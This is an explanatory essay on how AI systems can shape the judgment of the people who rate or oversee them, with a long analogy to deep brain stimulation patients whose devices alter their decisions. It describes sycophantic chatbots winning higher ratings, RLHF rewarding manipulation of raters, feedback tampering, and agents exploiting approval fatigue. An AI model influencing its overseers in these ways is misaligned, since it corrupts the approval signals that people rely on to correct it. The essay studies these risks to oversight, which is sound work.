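# Overseers whose judgment is shaped by the AI system they oversee

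## How an AI system can change the people who judge it

Human oversight is the practice of having people watch, approve, correct or stop an AI system. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who supervise high-risk systems be able to interpret an output, override it or disregard it. Developers also use human judgment during training, when people's ratings of a model's answers help determine which answers it gives later. An overseer is anyone whose judgment serves one of these purposes, such as a paid rater, a user who presses a thumbs-up button, or an engineer who reviews a plan before a program carries it out.

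Oversight works to the extent that the overseer's judgment reflects the quality of the system's work. But the text, recommendations and plans that AI systems produce also affect a person's cognitive state. This term covers everything in the person that affects how they evaluate an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and mood. When an output changes the cognitive state of the person who then rates it, the rating partly measures the system's influence on that person.

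### The oversight loop

Oversight is a loop of four steps. The system produces an output, such as an answer, a ranked list of videos or a proposed action. A person judges it. The judgment reaches the system as an approval signal, such as a rating, a click, a choice between two answers or a permission. The signal then changes the system if developers train on it, or what the system may do next if it is a permission.

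When a user approves an AI agent's action, the same click can serve as both oversight and training data. AI agents are programs that carry out many steps on a user's behalf, such as editing files or making purchases, and developers design them to pause for approval along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user is also its overseer, and that developers can use the same interactions for further training.

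Suppose a man has quarreled with his sister over money and asks a chatbot whether he should apologize. The chatbot replies that he acted reasonably and owes her nothing. It leaves out how the argument may have looked to her, which could have helped him judge. The app then asks him to rate the answer. Before reading it, he had doubts and might have found such an answer one-sided. The reply has made him more confident that he was right, so it seems accurate to him and he rates it highly. If developers train on ratings like his, the model will produce more such replies.

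Talking to a sycophantic chatbot, one that agrees with or flatters people at the expense of accuracy, can change both how people judge their own conduct and how they rate the chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 participants recall a conflict from their own lives and discuss it over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the replies higher, by 9% according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It is less clear whether the change in how they saw the conflict caused the higher ratings, since people may simply enjoy agreement.

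### How approval changes a system

Reinforcement learning is a common way to turn approval into a change in behavior. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define it in the *International AI Safety Report* as a technique that improves a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalizing undesirable ones. Training adjusts the policy, the rule the system uses to choose its outputs or actions, so that outputs that earned a high score become more likely. The procedure does not record why those outputs scored well.

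Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgments to score a model's answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. This lets training continue over far more answers than people could read, but whatever influenced the raters also influences the training. If a confident tone swayed them, the reward model will tend to score confidence highly, and the language model will keep earning reward for it after the raters have finished. Developers now also train on material generated from written descriptions of how a model should behave, though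 human feedback still plays a central role.

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products to show a user, and they judge approval mainly from behavior such as clicks, purchases and minutes watched. These choices train the system, though few users would think of themselves as its overseers. What a person watches today can affect what they click on next month, so time matters more here than in a single rating. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observe that a recommender cannot make someone addicted in one step, but a capable system that optimizes over many steps could shift a user gradually.

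### Three routes to the overseer's judgment

An AI system can change what its overseer wants and what the overseer believes about the system's work. Training can also teach the system to influence the overseer, because doing so raises its score.

A preference shift is a change in what a person wants, rather than in what they believe, as a result of interacting with a system. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, someone is deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could lead them to believe that the land is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there, so that they apply their old standard to false information. It could also cause a preference shift by leaving their beliefs about the forest accurate but pushing them toward the view that economic needs should override environmental protection.

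False beliefs about the work itself are often ordinary. Mitchell and colleagues collect studies in which users took fluent prose, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers also assumed that an agent's stated plan reliably predicted what it would do. All of these people still wanted correct answers and working code, but they approved outputs that looked like what they wanted.

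Changes in what users want may also affect their ratings differently from changes in what they believe. Sharma and colleagues classified over 500,000 conversations that users of the Claude chatbot had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above average in conversations with signs that the user had adopted false beliefs because of the chatbot. It was well below average in those with signs that the user had made value judgments or taken actions that were not authentically theirs, because those signs often included expressions of regret. This pattern is plausible because a person who holds a false belief has no reason to mark down the answer that produced it. However, the evidence is observational. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. The low ratings also come from people who had noticed the problem,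 and a preference shift that the person never notices might not lower the rating.

An AI system can learn through training to influence its overseer, by changing what the overseer wants or believes. Suppose two chatbots produce the same flattering sentence, one because it is repeating a pattern from novels in its training text and the other because raters rewarded flattery. The sentence affects the reader the same way in both cases, but further training on approval will make the second chatbot better at flattery and at anything else that sways raters. Researchers call the general problem feedback tampering, which means raising the approval signal by acting on the person or process that produces it, without doing the task better. Bengio and colleagues warn that RLHF may reward models for manipulating users in this way.

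### Side effect, incentive and intent

An AI system can change its overseers' judgment purely as a side effect. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports three controlled experiments on how giving feedback affects the people who give it. On tasks with an objectively correct answer, people who gave feedback came to trust the system less and to think it less accurate, whether or not their feedback had improved it. The drop did not appear when the feedback was a matter of opinion. Lower trust does not benefit the system, so a reward for influencing overseers cannot explain the result.

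Carroll and colleagues say, informally, that a training setup creates an incentive for a behavior if the behavior increases the reward a system receives during training. An influence incentive is present when the best-scoring policies change the overseer's cognitive state. One way to look for such an incentive is to draw a causal diagram, with arrows from the system's actions to the things they affect and on to the score. If a path from action to score passes through the overseer's state, the system has an incentive to influence that state. A recommender that maximizes the sum of its rewards over time has such a path, because the post it shows a user today can change the user and so affect what they click on tomorrow.

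A system may have an incentive to manipulate people and never act on it. It may have had too little data or training to learn how, or training may have produced a different policy that scores well enough. A system whose outputs barely affect people has little to gain from trying. A system can also learn manipulative behavior without an incentive, as the chatbot did when it picked up flattery from novels in its training text. Carroll and colleagues conclude that an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, but they expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulative behavior that systems learn in practice.

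Intent is harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behavior if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. This definition makes no claim about the system's moral status. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in a way that maintains or increases its influence on the person. A chatbot that flattered everyone alike would not show intent on this test, but one that switched to deference with raters who disliked flattery would look more like it was planning. In 2023, the researchers found no consensus on how to measure any of this.

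### Where manipulation begins

Carroll and colleagues characterize manipulation by four features: incentive, intent, covertness, and harm. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Each feature seems reasonable alone but causes trouble as part of a definition.

Covertness is supposed to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but does not assent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as counterexamples, since they are hard to miss yet commonly counted as manipulation. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) asks what has to stay hidden: the aim, the psychological mechanism,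 or the fact that a machine wrote the text. If hiding machine authorship is enough, all undisclosed AI writing would be manipulative. Disclosure may not help the reader much. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, some participants were told that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The flattering version changed judgments in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

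An action harms someone only if they would have been better off without it. Comparing a person with their earlier self is a poor test of this, because people change anyway and many changes are good, such as learning the news from a news feed. Some researchers therefore use an inaction baseline, which is how the person's judgment would have developed had the system done nothing. This is more sensible, but it is not clear whether "nothing" for a recommender means random posts, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Even after choosing a baseline, someone must still decide which departures from it are bad.

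A few researchers treat all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it is harmful. Carroll and colleagues object that this would count a tutoring program as manipulative for ordering math exercises to improve learning, though the program is useful only because it changes what students believe. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a narrower definition, influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy, but the word "deliberately" raises the problem of intent again. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of how to evaluate influence that no identifiable human intention explains. Klenk looks for indifference instead, counting influence as manipulative when its source selects it for its effect without regard to whether it gives the person good reasons. That account fits a system trained on approval fairly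 well. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still dispute the line between manipulation and legitimate influence.

Overseers can leave much of this dispute unresolved. When an output raises approval by any means other than being good, approval becomes weaker evidence of good work, whatever those means are called.

### Shaped, mistaken and tired judgments

Overseers make mistakes for many reasons other than the AI system's influence. A rater who does not know the tax code may approve a bad answer about tax. A better-informed rater, or the same rater with a reference book, would correct the mistake. A tired overseer has the knowledge but fails to use it. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who get so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Rest or a lighter workload may restore their judgment.

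An AI system shapes an overseer's judgment when its outputs change the standard or the beliefs behind that judgment. The man who quarreled with his sister may be well rested and know every relevant fact about the quarrel, and he would probably give the same rating tomorrow. Ignorance and fatigue can cause wrong rejections as well as wrong approvals, but the errors from shaping lean toward approval, because training on approval favors influence that raises ratings.

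The categories can overlap. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve whatever is easy to skim, developers treat those approvals as success, and training then favors confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which discourage scrutiny further. At that point fatigue is part of what the system exploits, even if nobody planned it. Mitchell and colleagues argue for the loop from known mechanisms and do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent, but they propose tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows more signs of fatigue. If the style stays constant, the overseer may only be tired.

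Deep brain stimulation (DBS) raises a similar problem in medicine. Surgeons implant electrodes that deliver an adjustable current to a region of the brain. The current can affect a patient's mood and preferences, and the patient also has a say in whether it stays on. Clinicians can sometimes switch the device off, ask again and compare the answers, whereas nobody can return a chatbot user to the state they were in before the conversation. Clinicians must still decide which of the patient's answers should count. A stimulator also does not ordinarily learn from the patient's approval, so there is no incentive behind its effect on the patient's judgment.

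## When a brain stimulator changes the patient's decision about the stimulator

In deep brain stimulation, wires under the skin connect electrodes in the brain to a battery-powered stimulator in the chest, and doctors can adjust the current without operating again. Most patients have a movement disorder such as Parkinson's disease, which causes tremor, stiffness and slowness. Psychiatrists also use the treatment for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and are testing it for depression and other conditions. Nobody knows exactly how it works. One hypothesis is that the current inhibits the neurons around the electrode, which has much the same effect as destroying the tissue but lasts only while the current is on.

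The current can alter a patient's attention and willingness to take risks as well as mood, so it may affect any medical decision the patient makes after the operation, not only those about the stimulator. A patient on medication can stop taking it at any moment, but a patient with a stimulator depends largely on a doctor for the settings (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, 2017). The doctor therefore has to work out how much weight a patient's request to change the settings deserves.

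### Consent and capacity

Before treating someone, a doctor needs informed consent, which means that the patient authorizes the treatment and understands what it involves. Only a patient with decision-making capacity can give it. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, use the law of England and Wales as their example. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that people over 16 have capacity. If someone challenges this, an assessor asks whether the patient can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. A patient who cannot do all of this lacks capacity only if the cause is an impairment of the mind or brain.

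The test applies to one decision at a time, so a patient may be able to agree to a blood test but not to choose between two operations. The legal answer is yes or no, even though people's abilities come in degrees. None of the test's questions concerns which option the patient prefers.

### The patient who chose the psychiatric ward

*Manipulation of mental competence*, a Dutch case report by Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004), describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps to control movement. Three years after the stimulation began, it had made him manic, and a mood stabilizer did not help. He behaved chaotically, showed megalomania, ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to decide for himself. When his doctors adjusted the settings, his mood returned to normal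 and he regained his insight and judgment. But his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed, and the doctors found no setting that controlled both problems.

This had developed gradually. At first, some levels of current let him move well without making him disinhibited, but according to Leentjens and colleagues, that range narrowed as the disease progressed.

The man could either live in a nursing home, bedridden but in good mental condition, or keep the stimulation and live on a long-term psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself acceptably. The doctors considered him competent when he was not receiving stimulation, so they relied on the choice he made then. He chose the stimulation and the ward, and was legally committed in accordance with his wishes.

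The doctors avoided the most obvious mistake of accepting a manic man's wish to stay manic. But his condition without stimulation was not neutral either, because he made the choice while unable to get out of bed, and only one option promised relief from that. The arrangement also made it hard for him to reconsider. Once stimulation resumed, he would again lack capacity, so his doctors could give full weight to a change of mind only by reducing the stimulation and asking him again. Philosophers have disagreed over whether autonomy or authenticity better explains his choice. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, finds such interpretations somewhat speculative and notes that one rests on a single patient's testimony.

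### Whether a patient can decide, and what the patient decides

The Dutch patient's stimulator determined whether he could make a decision at all. Meier and D'Sa call this a threshold effect because it moves a patient across the line between having and lacking decision-making capacity. Stimulation can move a patient in either direction. They imagine a patient named Margaret, whose epilepsy responds well to stimulation. When her device is off, seizures make it difficult for her to retain and weigh information, so she needs it on to make complex decisions. Doctors therefore cannot assume that a patient thinks more clearly with the stimulator off.

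A supra-threshold effect leaves the patient's capacity to decide intact but changes which option they pick. In another of their fictional cases, Ruth has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease that improves her movement but lowers her mood. She then learns she has bowel cancer, and the surgeons offer her two operations. The simpler one would create a stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. This would improve her quality of life but leave the cancer in place. The more difficult operation would attempt to remove the cancer and might prolong her life.

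Ruth first meets the surgeons with the device on. She understands both options and passes the capacity test, but she is pessimistic and finds the larger operation's risks and long recovery unacceptable. She attends the second consultation with the device off. She passes the test again, but her mood is better and she feels more confident that she could manage the larger operation.

The capacity test cannot detect the change, because Ruth has capacity on both occasions. Surgeons who met her only once would have heard a competent patient give sensible reasons. She is much like an overseer who is well informed and well rested but whose standards have shifted under the influence of an AI system.

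Ruth is fictional, but there is evidence for the effects her story relies on. Researchers have observed changes in risk aversion among Parkinson's patients with stimulators. Meier and D'Sa also cite findings that stimulation can change how many factors a patient is able to consider and how quickly they process information. Stimulation can also affect how fluently a patient speaks, which may change what the doctor tells them. In other patients the current raises mood instead of lowering it. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* describes this in a 73-year-old man with Parkinson's disease and no psychiatric history.

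### Asking the patient twice

Meier and D'Sa propose using the off switch to find such effects. If a patient with a stimulator seems to lack capacity, doctors should change the state of the device at least once before concluding that the patient cannot decide. They base this on the Mental Capacity Act, which requires all practicable steps to help a person make their own decision. If the patient has capacity, the doctor should offer to change the state of the device and then ask about the treatment again. If the two answers match, Meier and D'Sa see no need to investigate further. If they differ, the patient has an on/off discrepancy, and someone must decide which answer to follow.

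The doctor has to wait before asking again, because the effects of stimulation take time to fade after someone switches the device off. Clinicians call this interval the washout period, and it can last up to a few hours. Its length seems to depend mainly on where the electrodes are, and it differs slightly between patients. If the device was off to begin with, the doctor instead waits for the stimulation to take effect.

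The scar tissue around the electrodes is probably permanent, and stimulation may cause small long-term changes in the brain. Meier and D'Sa think that effects which are reversible at first may become less so after long stimulation, and they want doctors to warn patients of this. If that happened, the patient would lose the comparison that the check depends on.

Few other treatments suit the check as well as DBS. Brain surgery that removes or destroys tissue is irreversible, and the effects of electroconvulsive therapy last too long after each session. The half-lives of psychiatric drugs range from a few hours to several weeks, so a doctor could try the check with a short-acting drug such as methylphenidate but not with many others.

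Checking some patients' decisions with the stimulator switched off may be unsafe. If the device treats a psychiatric disorder, this could cause extreme distress or make the patient a danger to themselves or others. A competent patient may also refuse the check and still keep the right to choose a treatment.

Two answers may not be enough to isolate the effect of the current. Patients usually remember the first consultation, and some may repeat their answer because they feel committed to it. Others may change their answer because they slept badly or talked to a relative in the meantime. Switching the device on and off several times would help separate these causes, but it would take more of everyone's time and leave the patient untreated for longer.

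### Five responses to a discrepancy

Meier and D'Sa describe five ways to proceed when the answers differ. They do not say which is best, partly because that would require a theory of which preferences are authentic.

One option is to follow the preference the patient expresses when the device is in its usual state. If Ruth normally has her stimulator on, she would get the simpler operation. She has done most of her thinking in that state and will probably live with the result in it, so she is more likely to remain satisfied with her choice. But the usual state may change, and if her doctors later had to reduce the stimulation, she might regret having turned down the chance to remove the cancer.

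Following the latest decision is closest to what hospitals already do, since patients often revise their choices until the date of treatment. This rule also gives patients the most time to gather information and reflect. But they may make their latest decision in a state they have spent very little time in. Ruth's second consultation took place with the device off, so this rule would give her the larger operation. If the consultations had been in the opposite order, it would give her the simpler one.

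The earliest decision will often match the one from the usual device state, because most patients arrive at their first consultation with the device on its usual settings. However, the date when someone seeks help for a new illness is arbitrary with respect to the stimulator, and the patient has had the least time to think. An earlier decision also does not legally bind a patient who still has capacity, so this strategy would need a new legal mechanism.

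Doctors could also show patients the reasons they gave in the other state. The doctor first asks the patient for a decision and the reasons for it, and records the reasons word for word. After the washout period, or once the stimulation has taken effect, the doctor asks again under otherwise identical conditions. After answering, the patient sees the earlier reasons and says whether they make a difference. Most patients will remember roughly what they said, since stimulation of most brain areas has no known effect on memory. The record is meant to present the earlier reasoning as neutrally as possible.

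Meier and D'Sa expect confrontation to give the most detailed picture, but it has serious limits. Patients often cannot separate the effects of the current from their own reasoning, and they combine the two into an account that seems coherent to them. Ruth might say that the recovery would be too hard for her, without realizing that the stimulator had made it seem so. The patient's final answer also comes from whichever state is tested second, unless the doctor switches the device back and repeats the exercise. If the answers still differ, the patient has no neutral state in which to compare them, because the device is always either on or off.

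A clinician could try to judge which answer fits better with the rest of the patient's life, but few know their patients well enough for that. A relative might, but a competent patient would have to agree to involve them, and the relative would be another influence on the decision. The process would also take a lot of clinicians' time.

The remaining strategy is to redesign the treatment options until the patient makes the same choice in both states, so that doctors don't have to favor one state over the other. Ruth's surgeons might, for example, offer so much support during recovery that she would accept the larger operation even when her mood was low. But doctors can only offer what is medically possible, and her choice among the new options may also differ between states. If they removed every option on which her answers differed, Ruth might only be consenting to a plan they had effectively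 chosen for her. Meier and D'Sa would then use one of the other strategies.

### When the decision is about the stimulation

Ruth is deciding about cancer surgery, and the stimulator affects that decision only incidentally. The Dutch patient was deciding about the stimulation itself, which makes some of the strategies harder to apply. Suppose a patient wants the device on whenever it is on, and off whenever it is off. If doctors follow the preference from her usual state, they will keep whichever setting they have already been using. Redesigning the options may not help either, since what she objects to in one state is what she wants in the other.

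Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015), in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, describe such a patient in a thought experiment. She has anorexia and validly consents to stimulation. While the current is on, her desires change. She welcomes this and tells her care team that she would like more stimulation in the future. When the current stops and its effects wear off, she is horrified by what happened to her and withdraws her consent.

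Her stimulated self wants to be treated, but Maslen and colleagues think it takes more argument to justify siding with that self and dismissing her refusal as a symptom of the illness. Some researchers regard the extreme importance that people with anorexia place on thinness as pathological because it is so closely tied to the diagnostic criteria. But those criteria assume that it is pathological, so they can't be used as evidence for it.

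Her wish to continue also needs scrutiny, because its meaning depends on how the stimulation works. If the current reduced a compulsion or the anxiety that makes it hard for her to think about her weight, it could improve her ability to decide. If it acted on the brain's reward system, it might strongly motivate her to eat or to continue the stimulation without changing her view of whether either was good for her. Maslen and colleagues note that people, including some with addictions, can be motivated to pursue things they neither enjoy nor value. In that case, her requests for more stimulation would be poor evidence that she endorsed it.

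Even without stimulation, people with anorexia often have unstable preferences. They may want to gain weight at one time and panic at the thought of it at another. Maslen and colleagues therefore advise doctors to consider the pattern and stability of a patient's preferences over time, both on and off stimulation, rather than look for one true self. They also recommend encouraging the patient to reflect in both states. This should be more reliable than a single cross-check, because one unusual day would matter less. But if a patient always said yes with the device on and no with it off, her doctors would understand the pattern and still have to decide what to do.

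### How often stimulation changes what patients want

Such cases may give an exaggerated impression of what usually happens. Much of the ethical debate began with interview studies from the early 2000s, in which some Parkinson's patients said they no longer felt like themselves. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, discusses two criticisms of this debate. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argue that it relies on limited evidence, and often on speculation, about how widespread the changes are and whether they are caused by the stimulation or by something else, such as the progress of the disease. Robyn Bluhm and colleagues argue that extreme cases, such as those involving mania, raise different kinds of concerns from those that patients typically face. If they are right, the Dutch patient's case is a poor guide to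 what happens to ordinary patients.

A more recent review suggests the evidence is still thin. Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues (2025), in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, examined 77 publications from 2014 to 2024. Reviews, commentaries and similar texts made up 65 of them, 10 were interview studies, and only 2 were original articles with quantitative data. In one publication, the family of a woman with severe Tourette's syndrome worried about changes in her political and religious views after treatment, but she preferred the result overall and felt more "normal". Some writers argue that ethicists have mistaken patients' difficulties readjusting to everyday life for personality changes. Changes in medication and earlier psychiatric conditions may explain other cases.

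All this makes it plausible that most patients keep their values, but the support is weak, because it mostly shows that the evidence for widespread change is poor. A better test would be to ask patients about their values before and after the operation, and compare them with similar patients who did not have it. Asking patients whether they have changed would not be enough, because families often see the changes differently from the patients, as Shaw and colleagues report.

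### Patients who ask for more current

Some patients enjoy the effects of stimulation on their mood. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 18 people who had received stimulation for the disorder. Seven described brief hypomanic phases, periods of unusually high mood and energy, after a change of settings, usually an increase in voltage. The phases lasted about two days, and most of the seven wished they had lasted longer, although two also found them a bit too much.

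*Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an article in Nautilus by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a patient who asked for this effect. He was a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and an anxiety disorder, and his electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety at each from 1 to 10. At 1 volt he rated his well-being about 2 and his anxiety 8, and at 2 volts he rated them 3 and 6. At 4 volts his well-being reached 10 and he felt no anxiety. At 5 volts the feeling was almost out of control, and his anxiety rose to 7.

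He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, where his mood and anxiety were about normal. The next day he asked for a higher voltage, because he wanted to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, arguing that permanent elation might not be healthy and that people need room for their mood to vary. The patient accepted this and went home, but eventually stopped coming to his checkups.

A cross-check between high and low current might not have exposed a problem with this request. The man made it at 3 volts, in what he and Synofzik had agreed was a fairly normal state. He no longer felt the effects of 4 volts, but he remembered them. Synofzik and two colleagues later wrote that doctors are not obliged to exceed established therapeutic levels at a patient's request. They thought that raising someone's happiness in this way was not necessarily unethical, but that there was too little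 evidence of a benefit to justify the cost.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) reports a much earlier case in which the patient controlled the current. A 48-year-old woman with chronic pain had received an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and a device that let her stimulate herself and adjust the current. The stimulation produced erotic sensations, and she began to use it compulsively. According to Nautilus, she sometimes spent whole days on it over the next two years, neglecting her hygiene and losing interest in her husband and children. She developed an irregular heartbeat several times and an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Counting her button presses as approval would have made the treatment look very successful despite these harms.

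### Tuning the current by the patient's ratings

Doctors may take a patient's pleasure into account when they choose the stimulator's settings. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* discusses smiles, mirth and changes in mood as possible guides to which electrode contact to use and how much current to apply. These reactions might indicate that a setting will be more effective, but according to the paper, nobody knows how well they predict the outcome. About two-thirds of the contacts produce no notable reaction of this kind.

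In Tübingen, Synofzik tried the voltages by hand and used his own judgment as well as the man's ratings. A program that tried different voltages and kept the one with the best ratings would have settled on 4 volts. The man would have reported honestly and accurately how he felt. But his ratings would have been less reliable as a judgment of which setting was best for him, because the current that the program was adjusting also produced the mood in which he gave them.

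Such a program would have an influence incentive, since changing the patient's mood would be the most direct way to raise its score. It would not need to plan anything or know what a mood is. With Synofzik in charge, the choice of 3 volts also reflected factors that the ratings left out, including his view of what a healthy mood is and the fact that a higher voltage would have drained a $5,000 battery too quickly.

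## When a changed judgment still deserves authority

A person's judgment may still deserve to be followed after a stimulator or an AI system has changed it. Every judgment has causes, including upbringing, illness and recent conversations. Doctors and developers need a way to tell the causes that undermine a judgment from those that leave it intact or improve it.

Much of the philosophical work on DBS treats this as a question of authenticity, or living in accordance with one's "true self". Philosophers disagree about what that self is, so they can reach different verdicts on the same person. Ruth, a fictional patient described by Meier and D'Sa, is a good test case because she is competent throughout. She is too pessimistic to accept the larger cancer operation when her stimulator is on, but is willing to have it when the stimulator is off.

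Suppose a developer pays a rater named Dennis to compare answers to tax questions. At first he prefers answers that note uncertainty. After six months of reading one model's confident answers, he finds such warnings evasive and marks down answers that include them.

### Values that last

A judgment may deserve authority because it fits what the person has long cared about. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) defend a version of this view in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*. They hold that the true self consists of those values and rational beliefs of a person that fit together. On their account, to value something is to believe that it is good and that one has reason to pursue it, so a value is different from an urge. Values that fit together tend to last because the person's other values and beliefs support them.

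This allows for great change. Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*, becomes generous after ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised. On one reading, this persuades him only because he already dislikes the thought of such a death. Pugh and colleagues think a person could replace all of their values over a lifetime and remain authentic, as long as each change made sense given something they still cared about at the time.

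Pugh and colleagues worry more about deep brain stimulation that changes a patient's values than about stimulation that changes only behavior. A 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease developed strong sexual urges under stimulation, which he did not want and could not control. His values had not changed, so he could still weigh the urges against the relief from his symptoms. Other patients have become apathetic. If a patient wants to continue treatment because she no longer cares about her own apathy, the treatment has damaged the values she would use to judge it, and Pugh and colleagues would give her preference much less weight.

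Ruth's doctors would therefore ask how her refusal fits with the rest of her life. If she has long put comfort ahead of living longer, the refusal fits her values, even though the current helped to produce it, but if she has always put up with hardship to have more time with her family, it seems out of character. Dennis has always wanted taxpayers to get correct answers, so his new dislike of warnings fits badly with his values. But a colleague might have admired confident people all her life and disliked warnings from her first day at work. Her ratings would be just as bad as his, even though they fit her lasting values.

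The account also has trouble with people who have two coherent sets of values, as some people with anorexia seem to. Such a patient cannot use her values to choose between the two sets, because those values are what she is choosing between. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill suggest that if only one set falls within the range of values that people widely accept as reasonable, that is some reason to think it better expresses her true self. Pugh and colleagues object that this measures a person's true self by other people's values. Doctors could then override a patient for her own good while claiming to respect her autonomy.

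### Feeling like oneself

*Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (Kraemer, 2011) treats authenticity as a mental state that people express by saying things like "I feel like myself". Some Parkinson's patients feel this way under stimulation and look back on their years of untreated illness as a time when they were not themselves. Others feel that the treatment has taken their real self away. Feeling authentic need not be pleasant, so it is not the same as happiness. *Authenticity or autonomy?* (Kraemer, 2013) raises the possibility that the Dutch patient who chose the psychiatric ward felt authentic when stimulated. If he did, he may have had reasons for his choice besides being able to move.

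Other accounts require reflection as well as a feeling. In an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a drug addict wants the drug but wishes that this desire did not move her. She does not identify with the desire, so acting on it is not autonomous. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes internalist accounts from externalist ones. On internalist accounts, a desire is authentic if it passes the person's own scrutiny. Externalist accounts also require that the desire came about in the right way.

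Internalist accounts don't help Ruth's surgeons, because she identifies with her refusal when the device is on and with her willingness when it is off. Dennis would pass an internalist test too, since he sincerely believes he has become a better judge of tax advice. Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope argue that telling people to reflect carefully is of little use to someone who is unsure which of their desires are authentic, since the reflection might be inauthentic too. The addict's scrutiny works because her addiction hasn't changed her higher standards, whereas Dennis is using the standard that the model changed.

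### What the earlier self would have accepted

Asking what the person would have accepted beforehand avoids this problem, because the influence had not yet affected them. It also makes prior consent relevant. Suppose a patient with anorexia agrees to stimulation to care less about being thin, and it works. Pugh and colleagues think she can make sense of the change through her earlier wish for it, even if she doesn't know how the current produced it.

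When Ruth accepted a stimulator to help her move, she did not agree to become pessimistic about surgery. Dennis agreed to rate answers, but nobody asked whether he would mind if the work changed his standards. It is hard to say how he would have replied, because he might have welcomed "learning to appreciate a direct answer" and rejected "ceasing to care about missing warnings", although both could describe the same change over six months.

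Giving the earlier self a veto would also block changes that people are right to be grateful for. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience "personally transformative" if it changes a person's values, as becoming a parent can. Someone who does not want children may come to prefer life with a child over any alternative. Ignoring everything that person learns from being a parent would be strange, but relying only on the parent's view causes a different problem.

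### Why later approval cannot settle the matter

Economists and lawyers know this problem from the debate over nudges, which steer people through how a choice is presented, without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes this to mean that a nudge is legitimate if the person would be glad of it afterward, given all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational biases.

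Suppose a government nudges a man who prefers to remain childless into adopting. He grows to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test of making him better off by his own judgment. But the nudge was supposed to help him achieve his own goals, and it succeeded by giving him different ones. Better information would not fix this, because he is not mistaken about anything. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, accepts that the test is ambiguous when the nudge produces the later preferences.

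Pettigrew shows that requiring approval both before and after the change can fail too. Someone might value becoming a parent at 128 and remaining childless at 120. After adopting, he would value his life as a parent at only 12 and the childless alternative at 8. He would prefer parenthood at both times, but becoming a parent would make him think much less of his life, while remaining childless would leave him with only slight regret.

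Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves and take a weighted average of their values. If the present self gets three-quarters of the weight and the future self one-quarter, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Remaining childless scores 120, because his values would not change. Adopting scores lower, so a nudge toward it is not legitimate.

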